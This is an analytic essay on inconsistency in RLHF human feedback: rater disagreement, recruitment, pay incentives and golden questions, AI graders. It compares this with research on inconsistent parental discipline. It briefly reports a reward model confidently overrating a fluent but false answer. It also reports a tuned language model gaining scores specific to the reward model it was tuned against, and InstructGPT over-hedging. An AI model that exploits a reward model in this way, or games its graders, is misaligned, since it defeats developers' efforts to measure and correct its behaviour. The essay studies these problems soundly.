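A constructed preference is still informative. One rater in PRISM twice scored a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 and then 54. The same person might find the answer balanced one day and evasive the next. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of the settings where the choice comes up, it can make sense to treat this as a weak preference for A and train on it. Choices are a problem when the rater has no preference, or when they depend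 on something irrelevant, such as which response came first.

Converse's respondents answered abstract questions about policy, whereas a rater has two texts to read. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two texts is often easier, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect more trouble with judgments about harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

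### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues draw their own evidence from PRISM and from *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 raters each judged how harmful 150 prompts were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Hardly any dataset includes two scores from the same rater for the same item, so they used a program to find prompts with similar meanings. They counted a pair of similar items as inconsistent if the rater's two scores were at least 15 points apart. This was true of 19.9% of 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms.

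Neither figure measures self-consistency alone. In PRISM, 136 pairs counted as inconsistent, but only 65 of them involved the same response as well as the same prompt. In the others, the rater may have been scoring two answers of different quality. The share also depends heavily on which pairs are chosen, and it rose to 54.9% in a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold.

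The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers expected raters to score the two prompts differently. In one of the four, both prompts are about tormenting a cat, but one asks for more graphic detail. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies were cases in which a rater correctly gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher score.

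The three remaining pairs are a better test because the researchers considered the prompts in each pair equivalent. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Large gaps were much rarer (5%) for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between them.

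Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 PRISM cases in which a rater had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 of them (57%) to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be artifacts such as careless reading, and one to be a genuine but unsettled view. Because they had selected these cases for inconsistency, the 57% does not estimate how many ratings or raters in general lack an opinion.

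The classification is also partly circular. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar messages were classified as non-attitudes, which the researchers take as a sign that their categories are meaningful. But one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and they thought greetings gave none. The person who scored "Hi there!" at 10, 50 and 100 may have been bored or scored it relative to the other replies on the screen.

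The most worrying claim is that inconsistent raters lean in one direction rather than simply adding noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters judged content about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. However, PluriHarms defines consistency differently. It compares how widely a rater's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, with how widely they varied among random sets of prompts the rater had scored. A rater who sees a big difference between a trivial privacy question and a serious one will look inconsistent, while a strict rater who scores everything on a theme close to 100 will look consistent because the scale leaves little room for variation. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore arise because the measure counts strict raters as consistent.

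Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. Using only the consistent raters reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or about 11%, and using only the inconsistent raters reversed 11 verdicts. The reported figure is close only to the sum of the two, 28 of 150. A reversal also doesn't show which verdict was right, and the researchers say that whether filtering would produce better reward models remains an open question.

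### Is it just carelessness?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone, which developers could address by hiring more carefully, does not explain why raters are inconsistent. They say the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, though they give no figures for this. As further evidence, they note that it varies with the wording and content of prompts. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted which raters would be inconsistent, so screening raters by those traits wouldn't help much.

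The reply is reasonable for the reactor prompts but weaker for the greetings. Someone who skims is likely to react to alarming words, but a careful reader might score "Hi there!" as arbitrarily as a skimmer would. For a developer, it hardly matters whether the rater of a greeting had no opinion or didn't bother to form one, because the score is uninformative either way.

Better statistical models of noise already exist. A Bradley–Terry model, for example, can include a separate reliability for each rater or an adjustment for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these tools but argue that developers should handle each cause of disagreement differently, by discarding non-attitudes, rewriting confusing questions and keeping genuine minority preferences. They also argue that standard noise models work poorly when errors lean in one direction.

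A model that allowed for each rater's strictness could in principle account for a lean like the 13-point gap. The lack of data is a stronger reason for doubt. A single label from a rater could reflect a firm conviction or a random choice, and no formula can distinguish the two. Repeating items would help, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of them would add only $250 to a $5,000 project.

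### What pooling removes

Random errors cancel out when ratings are averaged. PluriHarms included two equivalent prompts about finding weaknesses in an app. About 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, but the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3 because the differences ran in opposite directions and almost cancelled out.

The results for the reactor prompts were different. A similar share of raters, about 24%, scored them more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. The wording of the first prompt pushed raters in the same direction, so a 15-point gap remained after pooling 91 people. Constructed preferences average out only if the cues that shape them vary from rater to rater. If everyone sees the same eye-catching phrase or layout, adding raters will only reproduce its effect more precisely.

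Passing moods and fatigue can also affect raters' labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that pooling labels recovers the intended target only if each label is a noisy sample of one stable preference. If raters tend to be tired at the same point in a long session, their labels may shift together, and pooling wouldn't remove that shift. Datasets typically record only the prompt, the responses and the choice, so a developer couldn't see that this had happened.

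Non-attitudes distort the result less when raters with no opinion choose at random. Suppose 80% of raters with an opinion prefer A, but a quarter of all labels come from people with no opinion who choose at random. A's share falls to 72.5%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the scores shrinks from about 1.39 to 0.97, but A stays ahead. But people with no opinion may not choose at random. If 40% of labels come from such raters and they all pick B because it is longer, A's share falls to 48% and B wins.

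Disagreements that come from ambiguity, taste or values don't cancel out when labels are pooled. With more labels, a developer learns more precisely how many raters thought of 1957 and how many thought of 1963, but the user's question is no clearer. For the necklace and the pet, pooling finds the most common preference among the raters who were asked, and a different group could prefer the opposite.

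## Who gives the feedback and what they are paid for

If a different group of raters could reverse the verdict on the necklace or the pet, the choice of raters matters. What they are paid for also matters, because someone who earns more by finishing quickly, or by guessing what the employer wants, may not be reporting a preference.

### How many raters there really are

The early projects whose developers described their raters used small groups, rather than the crowd of strangers people imagine when they worry about contradictory feedback. Ouyang and colleagues deliberately kept InstructGPT's team to about 40 people so that they could stay in close touch with raters who did the work full time. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 prompts. If the 40 raters had shared these equally, each would have ranked the responses to about 830 prompts. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons,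 so each rater would have supplied roughly 5,000 to 30,000 comparisons.

In some projects, a few people produced much of the data. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues hired 10 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and 46 through the data company Surge AI. Five of these 56 people supplied about half of the data, including both comparisons and written example answers. At Anthropic, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data for Bai and colleagues, who chose their long-term raters from that group.

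This makes the pool of WebGPT contributors effectively smaller. If all 56 had contributed equally, two randomly chosen pieces of data would have a 1 in 56 chance of coming from the same person. Five people with a tenth of the data each already raise that chance to 5 × 0.1², or 5%, and the other 51 add about half a percentage point. The total is about 1 in 18, the same as for 18 equal contributors, and it is higher if the top five contributed unequally. The same calculation for Anthropic gives the equivalent of at most about 31 equal contributors. This is still more people than bring up most children, but it weakens the rival argument's premise that pooling draws on a great many independent judges. If one person supplies a tenth of the labels and favors bullet points, the others won't dilute that preference much.

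Some later datasets, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference with its thousands of raters, do have a crowd behind them.

The model also reflects the preferences of people other than the raters. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the raters' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the prompts in the reward model's training set, so they largely determined what the raters judged. These customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees and leaned towards their contacts. The researchers acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their raters and themselves, rather than any broader "human values".

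### Where they come from

Ouyang and colleagues sent their raters a voluntary, anonymous survey and received 19 replies. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. There were about as many men as women. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. These percentages are unreliable, since 22% is only about four people and more than half of the team didn't reply.

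Anthropic and OpenAI published within months of each other, and both hoped to make models helpful and harmless, but they took their labels from people with rather different backgrounds. Anthropic used Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Bai and colleagues invited only workers in the United States with "master" status, which Amazon gives to people with good records. They had tried the general and international workforce and thought its work considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. The contractors for OpenAI's WebGPT usually had at least an undergraduate degree.

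These descriptions are several years old and a poor guide to who rates for the same companies in 2026. Coyne's 2026 review of the field still relies on papers from 2019 to 2022 to explain how OpenAI and Anthropic use raters. The work has meanwhile become an industry, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions Scale AI, Appen and Outlier as examples of companies that provide such data.

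A test by Ouyang and colleagues with five groups of raters partly answers whether different people would have produced a different model. Their reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of unfamiliar raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had trained on. The small gap suggests that the reward models mostly learned what the raters had in common. But the researchers divided raters so that each group had a similar amount of data, not by nationality, age or politics, and all the raters had passed the same screening. The test therefore can't show whether replacing a company's young graduates with, for example, retired farmers would change the model.

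Differences between groups are clearer for offensive language. Coyne discusses "jury learning", a method Gordon and colleagues published in 2022. It models each rater separately, then lets the developer choose which groups determine the verdict and in what proportions. When Gordon and colleagues gave proper weight to people outside the majority in judging toxic comments, their classifier's measured performance fell. They concluded that no classifier can satisfy every user, so someone has to choose which users to disappoint.

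The mix of raters can change which response wins, even if no rater changes their mind or makes a mistake. Suppose that 80% of one group prefers a blunt refusal to a gentle one, and 40% of everyone else does. If the group supplies a fifth of the labels, 48% of all labels favour the blunt refusal and it loses. If the group supplies half, the share is 60% and it wins.

The law prevented OpenAI from using demographic criteria to hire a balanced team, so it asked applicants to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. Their answers measure confidence, which may not match knowledge.

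### Getting the job

The rest of OpenAI's screening mostly tested whether applicants' judgments matched the researchers'. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a score of 6, but made the final choice subjectively.

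A person who sincerely disagreed with OpenAI's researchers on a third of comparisons would therefore have struggled to get hired. This screening removes some disagreement before anyone collects a training label, and it probably removes unusual tastes as well as carelessness.

Nakano and colleagues gave applicants a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every rater do the same ones, which let them monitor agreement as the project went on.

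Bai and colleagues checked raters' writing instead of their agreement because they guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They never tested this guess directly. Their approach probably preserved more variety among raters, but it may also have led to the poor agreement between raters and researchers that they later reported.

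### Paying by the task or by the hour

Paying raters by the task rewards them for rushing unless the employer can detect it. At $2 per comparison, a rater who spends ten minutes on each one, the average for WebGPT, would make $12 an hour, while one who skims both answers in two minutes would make $60.

Bai and colleagues found it easier to get excellent work on platforms such as Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. But MTurk workers, who usually earn a fixed amount per task, produced data much faster and accounted for about 80% of it. Raters paid by the task also earn less per hour when delays they can't control slow them down. When Anthropic introduced a slower version of its model, raters pointed out that conversations took longer, and the company raised the rate.

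OpenAI paid WebGPT's contractors by the hour. It still asked them in a survey which shortcuts they had found to work faster, so it evidently didn't assume that hourly pay would stop them from looking for shortcuts. Most respondents enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, but the survey left out people who quit during or soon after the trial. In the InstructGPT survey, 17 of 19 respondents called the pay fair and the other two were neutral.

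Raters on the newer platforms may be less satisfied. One Reddit user who claimed to have made almost $2,000 on Outlier complained of many low-quality jobs, and of people who tried to cheat and then protested when they lost their accounts and pay. This is one person's account, but economists would expect the problem it describes.

### Effort the employer can't see

Employers can read the labels but can't see how much thought went into them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for something the principal can't observe. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to raters. In its model, the company hides comparisons with known answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary ones and pays a bonus to raters who do well on the golden questions.

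The model represents effort as a number, θ, from 0 to 1. In one version, the rater thinks carefully about each pair with probability θ and otherwise flips a coin. In another, the rater looks at every pair but not very hard, which shrinks the difference between the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−θ(r_A − r_B)))

If one response scores 3 points higher than the other, a fully committed rater picks it 95% of the time. At θ = 0.5, the part-time coin-flipper picks it 73% of the time. The half-hearted reader picks it 82% of the time, because even someone skimming notices an obvious difference. When the scores are only 1 point apart, both of these less committed raters pick the higher-scoring response about 62% of the time.

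Raters receive a base wage, plus a bonus if their estimated effort on the golden questions clears a pass mark. They choose the level of effort that best balances expected pay against the trouble of earning it. The model assumes that they dislike risk and that each additional bit of effort is harder than the last.

Adding more golden questions measures effort more precisely but doesn't solve the problem, because raters adjust their effort to the test. Suppose a careful answer to a golden question is always right, a coin flip is right half the time, and the pass mark is 80%. With ten golden questions, a rater who is careful on 80% of pairs gets 90% right on average and has about a 93% chance of the bonus. With 100 questions, that rater would be almost certain to pass, and being careful on only 70% of pairs would give the same 93% chance. With 1,000 questions, about 64% is enough. As the test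 becomes more precise, effort falls towards 60%, the level at which a rater's average score equals the pass mark.

If the company raises the pass mark or changes the bonus, the rater will adjust their effort again. Liu and colleagues prove that this adjustment makes extra golden questions much less useful than one would expect from ordinary statistics. If effort were fixed above the pass mark, uncertainty about who gets the bonus would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n. When raters respond strategically and the company wants to hold them at a chosen level of effort, that uncertainty falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

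*How Humans Help LLMs*, by an overlapping team, shows that pay that rises steadily with measured quality works better than a single bonus, at least when there are many checks. It compares the two by how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it saw effort directly. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts this shortfall to about a quarter of its original size with steadily rising pay, but only to about 44% with a bonus. These results assume that raters calculate their interests closely, but a real rater may not know the pass mark or may take pride in the work.

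A golden question needs a clear answer and must look like an ordinary comparison. Liu and colleagues suggest taking the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, then perhaps having experts remove bad ones. For most of the six datasets they examined, one reward model matched the human labels more than 90% of the time on its most confident tenth of pairs. In an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, they compared golden questions with obvious checks like "Please select the first option". For each kind of check, they compared raters who got every check right with those who missed at least one, measuring both groups' accuracy on the remaining questions. The gap was wider with golden questions, so these were better at identifying careless raters.

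The reward model learned from earlier raters, and its confidence now helps decide which new raters earn a bonus. If the earlier raters shared a mistake, a new rater who avoids it may lose money. Golden questions test only easy pairs, so they can't show whether raters think carefully about hard ones.

*How Humans Help LLMs* considers another check, whether raters are consistent with themselves. This is fairer to people with unusual tastes, since an expert who compares a rater's labels with the expert's own can mistake honest disagreement for carelessness. But a rater who always picks the longer response would pass easily, and one who pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its choice might pass too. The rater using the chatbot would probably also do well on golden questions, even though the company is paying for human judgment.

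### Raters who misreport on purpose

*How Humans Help LLMs* distinguishes raters who label at random to save effort from those who might work hard but lie. It models the first kind and contrasts it with a 2024 model by Hao and Duan, in which raters misstate their preferences to shift the pooled result toward what they want.

A rater with an agenda can also reverse the gap between two scores, while random labels only narrow it. Suppose honest raters prefer response B to response A by 53% to 47% on questions about a political party, and one person who supplies a tenth of the labels always picks A. A's share then rises to about 52%, making it the preferred response. A single rater could plausibly supply that share of the labels in a team like WebGPT's.

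Golden questions and self-consistency checks would probably both miss a rater who answers the easy questions honestly and tells the same lie every time on the others. Hao and Duan's method estimates over repeated rounds which rater is most accurate, which works only if the questions have correct answers. Whether lying benefits the rater also depends on how the developer combines the labels.

Raters could also gain influence through milder misreporting. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a rater who called every slight preference moderate would have had more preferences counted than an honest colleague. Nothing suggests that anyone did this deliberately, but some people naturally use stronger words than others, which would have the same effect.

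A rater may think the sympathetic reply to the nervous speaker is patronising but pick it because the researchers would. Screening raters for agreement with the researchers encourages this. That choice is dishonest if the company wants the rater's own opinion, but it is what the rater is paid to do if the company wants its own opinion applied to thousands of new cases.

### When the instructions change

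Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions throughout the project, sometimes because raters found them confusing and sometimes because the researchers had a clearer idea of what they wanted to measure. At one point they stopped asking whether a response was potentially harmful, since raters had to speculate too much about how people would use it, and asked instead about specific features such as violent content or bad advice.

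The biggest change was that raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. If a user asks for something dangerous, a rater should favour the most helpful response under the training rule, but usually one that doesn't help under the evaluation rule. In the evaluation, raters could still choose a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was a high-stakes one such as medical advice or a loan application. For borderline cases, they were told to ask themselves which response they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you".

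Ouyang and colleagues didn't train on the stricter rule because a model taught to refuse might start refusing innocent requests, and because different applications call for different limits. But they also write that truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about", so they knowingly trained the model on priorities that differed somewhat from their own.

InstructGPT learned the priorities it was trained on. When a prompt told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This behaviour is undesirable, but it isn't evidence of muddled values, because the training labels had put the user's wishes first. The researchers also suspect that the model hedged too much because they had told raters to reward humility. Asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it explained at length that the outcome depended on many factors. In both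 cases the problem was probably in the instructions, which the raters followed well.

Anthropic gave its raters opposite instructions for two concurrent tasks. They chose the better response when asking for help and the worse one when trying to provoke bad behaviour. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict, since the safest answer to a dangerous request is often useless to the person asking. A reward model trained mainly to judge one quality did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on both could judge both, presumably because the conversation usually indicated which quality was at stake. A child allowed to shout in the garden but not in the library faces a similar contradiction and may not be confused by it.

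### Parent or parent's employee

The comparison with upbringing treats raters as parents. Coyne describes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, giving evidence and holding authority. These roles suggest that treating raters as parents is usually wrong.

A company might ask raters any of three questions about the replies to the nervous speaker. If it asks which reply best fits company policy, it is asking them to extend the designers' judgment. If it asks which reply most people would find kinder, it is asking for evidence about other people. If it asks which reply the system should give, and has raters answer as representatives of the public, it is treating them as having some authority over the system. The same person could honestly answer these questions differently.

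Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because Ouyang and colleagues describe themselves as "aligning to our preferences" and selected raters whose judgments matched their own. Such a rater is like a nanny who follows the parents' rules. The parents can always overrule her, and if two nannies disagree about bedtime, at least one has misunderstood the rules.

He puts Anthropic's 2022 project in the evidence category because Bai and colleagues mostly let raters use their own judgment. These raters are more like a teacher or family doctor whom the parents consult. Their opinions should influence the parents even when the parents disagree, but the parents still make the decisions.

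Raters' authority only weakly resembles that of parents. Coyne argues that a lone rater has no authority simply by being a rater. A group might have some, as a kind of small legislature, if it were a representative sample of the public and the company agreed to be bound by its decisions. Parents have authority as individuals, without being chosen to represent a population. OpenAI's screening would defeat the purpose of such a group, because a legislature shouldn't have to pass a test of agreement with the people it is meant to constrain.

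Many projects don't tell raters which role they have. Ouyang and colleagues asked theirs to check that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters so often disagree. He also warns that a company can advertise its raters as independent judges while keeping control of the outcome, and so appear less responsible for the harm its model does, much as a parent might blame a nanny for enforcing the parent's own rules.

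If the people who build a model are its nearest equivalent to parents, InstructGPT had one set of parents, and its roughly 40 raters were more like nannies hired by those parents. This makes the analogy less alarming if children are harmed when the people in charge disagree about the rules. It helps much less if the harm comes from unpredictable daily treatment, because nannies can each apply the same sensible rules differently.

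### Graders that aren't people

Developers increasingly use AI graders, which have partly replaced human raters. In one well-known method, Constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by written principles. Coyne reports that early studies found AI feedback about as effective as human feedback, or better, and that it is much cheaper. Liu and colleagues, writing about golden questions, note that developers mix human and AI labels from many sources. This is one reason developers can't judge a rater by how well the final model performs.

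Written principles change whose judgment shapes the feedback. An instruction to avoid harm leaves nearly all the judgment to the rater, whereas a detailed principle already contains some of the designers' preferences. The AI grader interprets the principle by drawing on the enormous body of human writing it was trained on, so its verdict mixes the designers' wishes with other people's habits of thought and language. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model infers principles from the choices of human raters, so any disagreement among the raters enters earlier, when the model infers the principles.

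Unlike an AI grader of this kind, Bai and colleagues' reward model learned from labels and not from principles, but it shows how a machine can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Although it had learned from raters, their largest reward model matched Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Fitting many labels had probably removed some of the individual raters' mistakes, much as the rival argument predicts. On a separate test of helpful, honest and harmless choices, the reward model scored 86%, while people in another study averaged 75%.

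But in three cases the reward model was confidently wrong, and all three involved honesty. In the worst, a user asked how American presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admitted that it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other response was fluent and detailed, but gave a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The model scored the second much higher. Researchers had written both responses, so the text was unlike anything in the model's training data, which may partly explain the error. Raters had similar weaknesses. Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work.

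Repeating the question wouldn't have exposed the error. A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, whether or not the score is accurate. If an AI grader is right about 85% of pairs and always gives the same answer to the same pair, asking it five times still gives the right answer on 85% of them. Five human raters who are each right only 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, produce a correct majority on about 90%. The majority is more accurate than the grader, even though the humans agree with each other far less than the grader agrees with itself.

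Tuning makes consistent scoring errors more dangerous because it trains the language model to produce whatever scores highly, including text that is reliably overrated. Random errors don't create a pattern for the model to learn. To look for this effect, Bai and colleagues divided their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and tuned a language model against only one of them. The two reward models' scores rose together for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for tuning gave higher scores than the other, so some of the language model's apparent progress was specific to that reward model.

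## What inconsistent discipline does to children

Parenting advice stresses consistency, and many studies have found that children whose parents discipline them inconsistently have more externalizing problems, meaning outward behaviour such as aggression, defiance and tantrums. But researchers have used "inconsistent" to mean several things, and most studies can't show whether the inconsistency caused the behaviour.

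### Within an episode and across episodes

Discipline can be inconsistent within a single episode of misbehaviour, as when a caregiver makes an empty threat, or across episodes, as when a caregiver laughs at a swear word on Saturday and punishes it on Tuesday.

Parents can fail to follow through on a threat without being unpredictable, and the reverse is also possible. A father who makes the same empty threat every evening is inconsistent within each episode, but he is predictable, and his daughter can learn that he won't carry it out. A father who punishes her on Monday and jokes about the same misbehavior on Tuesday may stick to his decision each time, but she can't tell in advance what he will do.

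Researchers usually measure inconsistent discipline with questionnaires that mix inconsistency within an episode and inconsistency across episodes. *Using Daily Diary Assessments to Better Understand the Role of Parental Consistency* (Van den Akker, Leijten and colleagues, 2023) gives the widely used Alabama Parenting Questionnaire as an example. The questionnaire's inconsistency scale includes items on whether parents threaten punishments they don't carry out and whether they let a child out of a punishment early, which are inconsistencies within an episode. It also includes an item on whether their punishments depend on their mood, which is inconsistency across episodes.

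Suppose parents answer these three questions on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). A mother who often makes empty threats and often cuts punishments short, but never punishes according to her mood, scores 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. A mother who rarely does either of the first two, but always punishes according to her mood, scores 2 + 2 + 5 = 9. If parents with high scores tend to have aggressive children, the total doesn't show which habit is responsible.

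Questionnaires also rely on parents' opinions of themselves. A mother who feels she is failing may describe herself as inconsistent and her child as difficult, even if she acts much like other mothers. Gardner (1989), in *Inconsistent parenting*, noted that interview studies had found a strong link between inconsistency and young children's conduct problems, while observational studies had found weaker ones. In her own study, she observed preschoolers at home and recorded whether mothers followed through on their demands during conflicts. Mothers of children with conduct problems were inconsistent in a larger share of conflicts than other mothers, so the link isn't only due to how mothers describe themselves. But she measured inconsistency within conflicts, and measuring it across conflicts would require observing a great many of them.

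### Why inconsistency might make behaviour worse

The psychologist Gerald Patterson described a cycle of coercion between parent and child. For example, a mother tells her son to turn off the television. He whines, she raises her voice, he screams, and she gives in, so he stops. The end of the demand rewards his screaming and the end of the noise rewards her giving in, so next time he is likely to scream sooner and she is likely to give in sooner.

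In this account, the boy learns to scream because screaming works, not because his mother's words and actions conflict. If she gave in every time, she would be more consistent, but he would probably learn faster. *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* reports an experiment in which children learned new behaviour faster and more strongly when they were rewarded every time than when they were rewarded only sometimes.

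Occasional rewards have a different effect. *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* describes the partial reinforcement extinction effect, in which behaviour learned through occasional reward lasts longer after rewards stop than behaviour learned through constant reward. Researchers have tested this mainly in animals, but the experiment on working memory suggests the same is true of children.

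One explanation, which *Affective–associative two-process theory* reviews, is that it takes longer to notice that an occasional reward has stopped. If a girl's supermarket tantrums have always earned her sweets, she can tell from the first refusal that something has changed. If they worked half the time, she would fail five times in a row about 3% of the time by chance, so she needs about five failures before she has good reason to think the rule is different. If they worked one time in ten, she would need 29 failures in a row before the probability of such a run under the old odds fell below 5%. Parents who used to give in only rarely may therefore face a long run of tantrums when they resolve to stop, and if they give in on the twentieth, they provide another occasional reward.

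The same effect can preserve good behaviour. *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule* suggests that parents should reward a new good habit every time at first, then gradually less often, so that the child learns quickly and the habit lasts. Inconsistent rewards make both good and bad habits harder to break, so they are not harmful in themselves.

Another explanation is that unpredictability itself harms children. Van den Akker and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A child who can't rely on a caregiver may form a less secure attachment. One who can't foresee the results of her actions may not develop a sense of control, which could make anger and frustration harder to manage. Unpredictable treatment may also disrupt the body's response to stress. They cite a study in which infants of less predictable mothers had an unusually weak cortisol (stress hormone) response to a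 painful event, though this correlation could have other causes.

These explanations make different predictions about a parent who sometimes punishes misbehaviour and sometimes ignores it. If inconsistent discipline harms children because misbehaviour gets them what they want, this parent should do little harm, since neither response does that. If it harms them because it is unpredictable, this parent should do harm too.

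### Asking adults to be inconsistent

Acker and O'Leary (1996), in *Inconsistency of mothers' feedback and toddlers' misbehavior and negative affect*, came close to directly testing the effects of inconsistent discipline. They had mothers talk on the telephone and told them how to respond when their toddlers made inappropriate demands for attention. Some mothers reprimanded the child consistently. Others reprimanded the child for half of the demands and gave positive attention for the rest, and their toddlers made many demands and were often upset. Reprimanding the child for half of the demands and ignoring the rest did not have this effect.

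In a further version, mothers responded to half of the demands with both a reprimand and attention, and ignored the rest. This did no harm either. Contradictory responses to a single demand were therefore less of a problem than friendly responses to some demands and reprimands for others. The results fit the idea that toddlers misbehave more when misbehaviour is clearly rewarded, and count against the idea that any unpredictable response makes them behave worse, at least in the short term. Behaviour during one telephone call can't show how years of unpredictability would affect a child's stress response.

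The experiment also leaves some doubt about whether inconsistency mattered. Acker and O'Leary compared inconsistent mothers with mothers who consistently reprimanded their toddlers, not with mothers who consistently gave friendly attention. Toddlers might have demanded just as much, or more, from a mother who welcomed every interruption.

An older laboratory study, *Effects of Inconsistent Punishment on Aggression in Children* (Deur and Parke, 1970), did include a comparison with constant reward. Boys punched a large doll. One group won a marble for every punch, a second won a marble for half of their punches and nothing for the rest, and a third won a marble for half and heard an unpleasant buzzer after the others. The experimenters then either stopped all rewards or sounded the buzzer after every punch, and measured how long the boys kept punching before they chose to quit. Boys who had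 experienced both marbles and the buzzer persisted longest.

Two of the groups had won marbles equally often, so occasional reward can't explain why one outlasted the other. The boys may have learned that a marble could follow a buzzer, which would have made later buzzers less discouraging. Similarly, a parent who mixes punishment with reward could make later punishment less effective. But punching a doll had won the boys prizes in the game, so their persistence doesn't show that they had become confused about whether hitting was wrong. Sawin and Parke's 1979 follow-up experiment split the inconsistency between two adults, which is closer to the situation of a child with several caregivers.

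### Two weeks of tantrums

Van den Akker and colleagues used diaries to measure both kinds of inconsistency in ordinary family life. In one sample, 134 Dutch mothers of children aged one and a half to three and a half recorded their child's tantrums for a week. In the other, 149 parents (nearly all mothers) of children aged three to eight recorded the most challenging behaviour of each day for two weeks. The researchers had deliberately recruited families with disruptive children for this sample.

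After each episode, parents ticked all their reactions on a list. The researchers sorted these into five kinds: positive attention (such as comforting), positive consequences (such as giving in), negative attention (such as getting angry), negative consequences (such as a time-out) and withholding attention. To measure consistency within episodes, they averaged the number of kinds each parent used per episode. A lower average counted as more consistent.

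For consistency across episodes, they used a formula called the index of qualitative variation:

IQV = K(1 − Σp²)/(K − 1)

K is the number of kinds of reaction, here five, and p is each kind's share of all the reactions a parent recorded. Suppose a mother records ten reactions, ignoring the child in eight and comforting the child in two. The squared shares are 0.64 and 0.04, which add up to 0.68, so the index is 5 × (1 − 0.68)/4, or 0.40. The researchers subtracted the index from 1 so that higher scores mean more consistency, which gives this mother 0.60. A parent who always reacted the same way would score 1, even if that reaction was shouting, and one who used all five kinds equally would score 0. The mothers of toddlers averaged 0.40, the score for someone who splits reactions 60–40 between two kinds. The other parents averaged 0.25.

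The main results are below. Each β is the change in a child's disruption score, in standard deviations, when a parent is one standard deviation more consistent and the other variables are held fixed.

| | Toddlers | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two kinds of consistency | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Consistency across episodes and disruption (β) | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| Consistency within episodes and disruption (β) | 0.06 | −0.17 |
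| Consistency across episodes, after also controlling for the kinds of reaction (β) | −0.44 | −0.09 |

In both samples, parents who were more consistent across episodes had children with milder disruptive behaviour. Consistency within episodes had no statistically significant link to disruptive behaviour after controlling for consistency across episodes. Together, the two measures explained an extra 10% of the variation in disruption among toddlers and 12% among older children.

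The difference between the two kinds of inconsistency is somewhat uncertain. For older children, the values of −0.24 and −0.17 are close, and only the first was statistically significant. The measure also left little room for inconsistency within an episode, since parents averaged about 1.5 kinds of reaction per episode for toddlers and 1.2 for older children.

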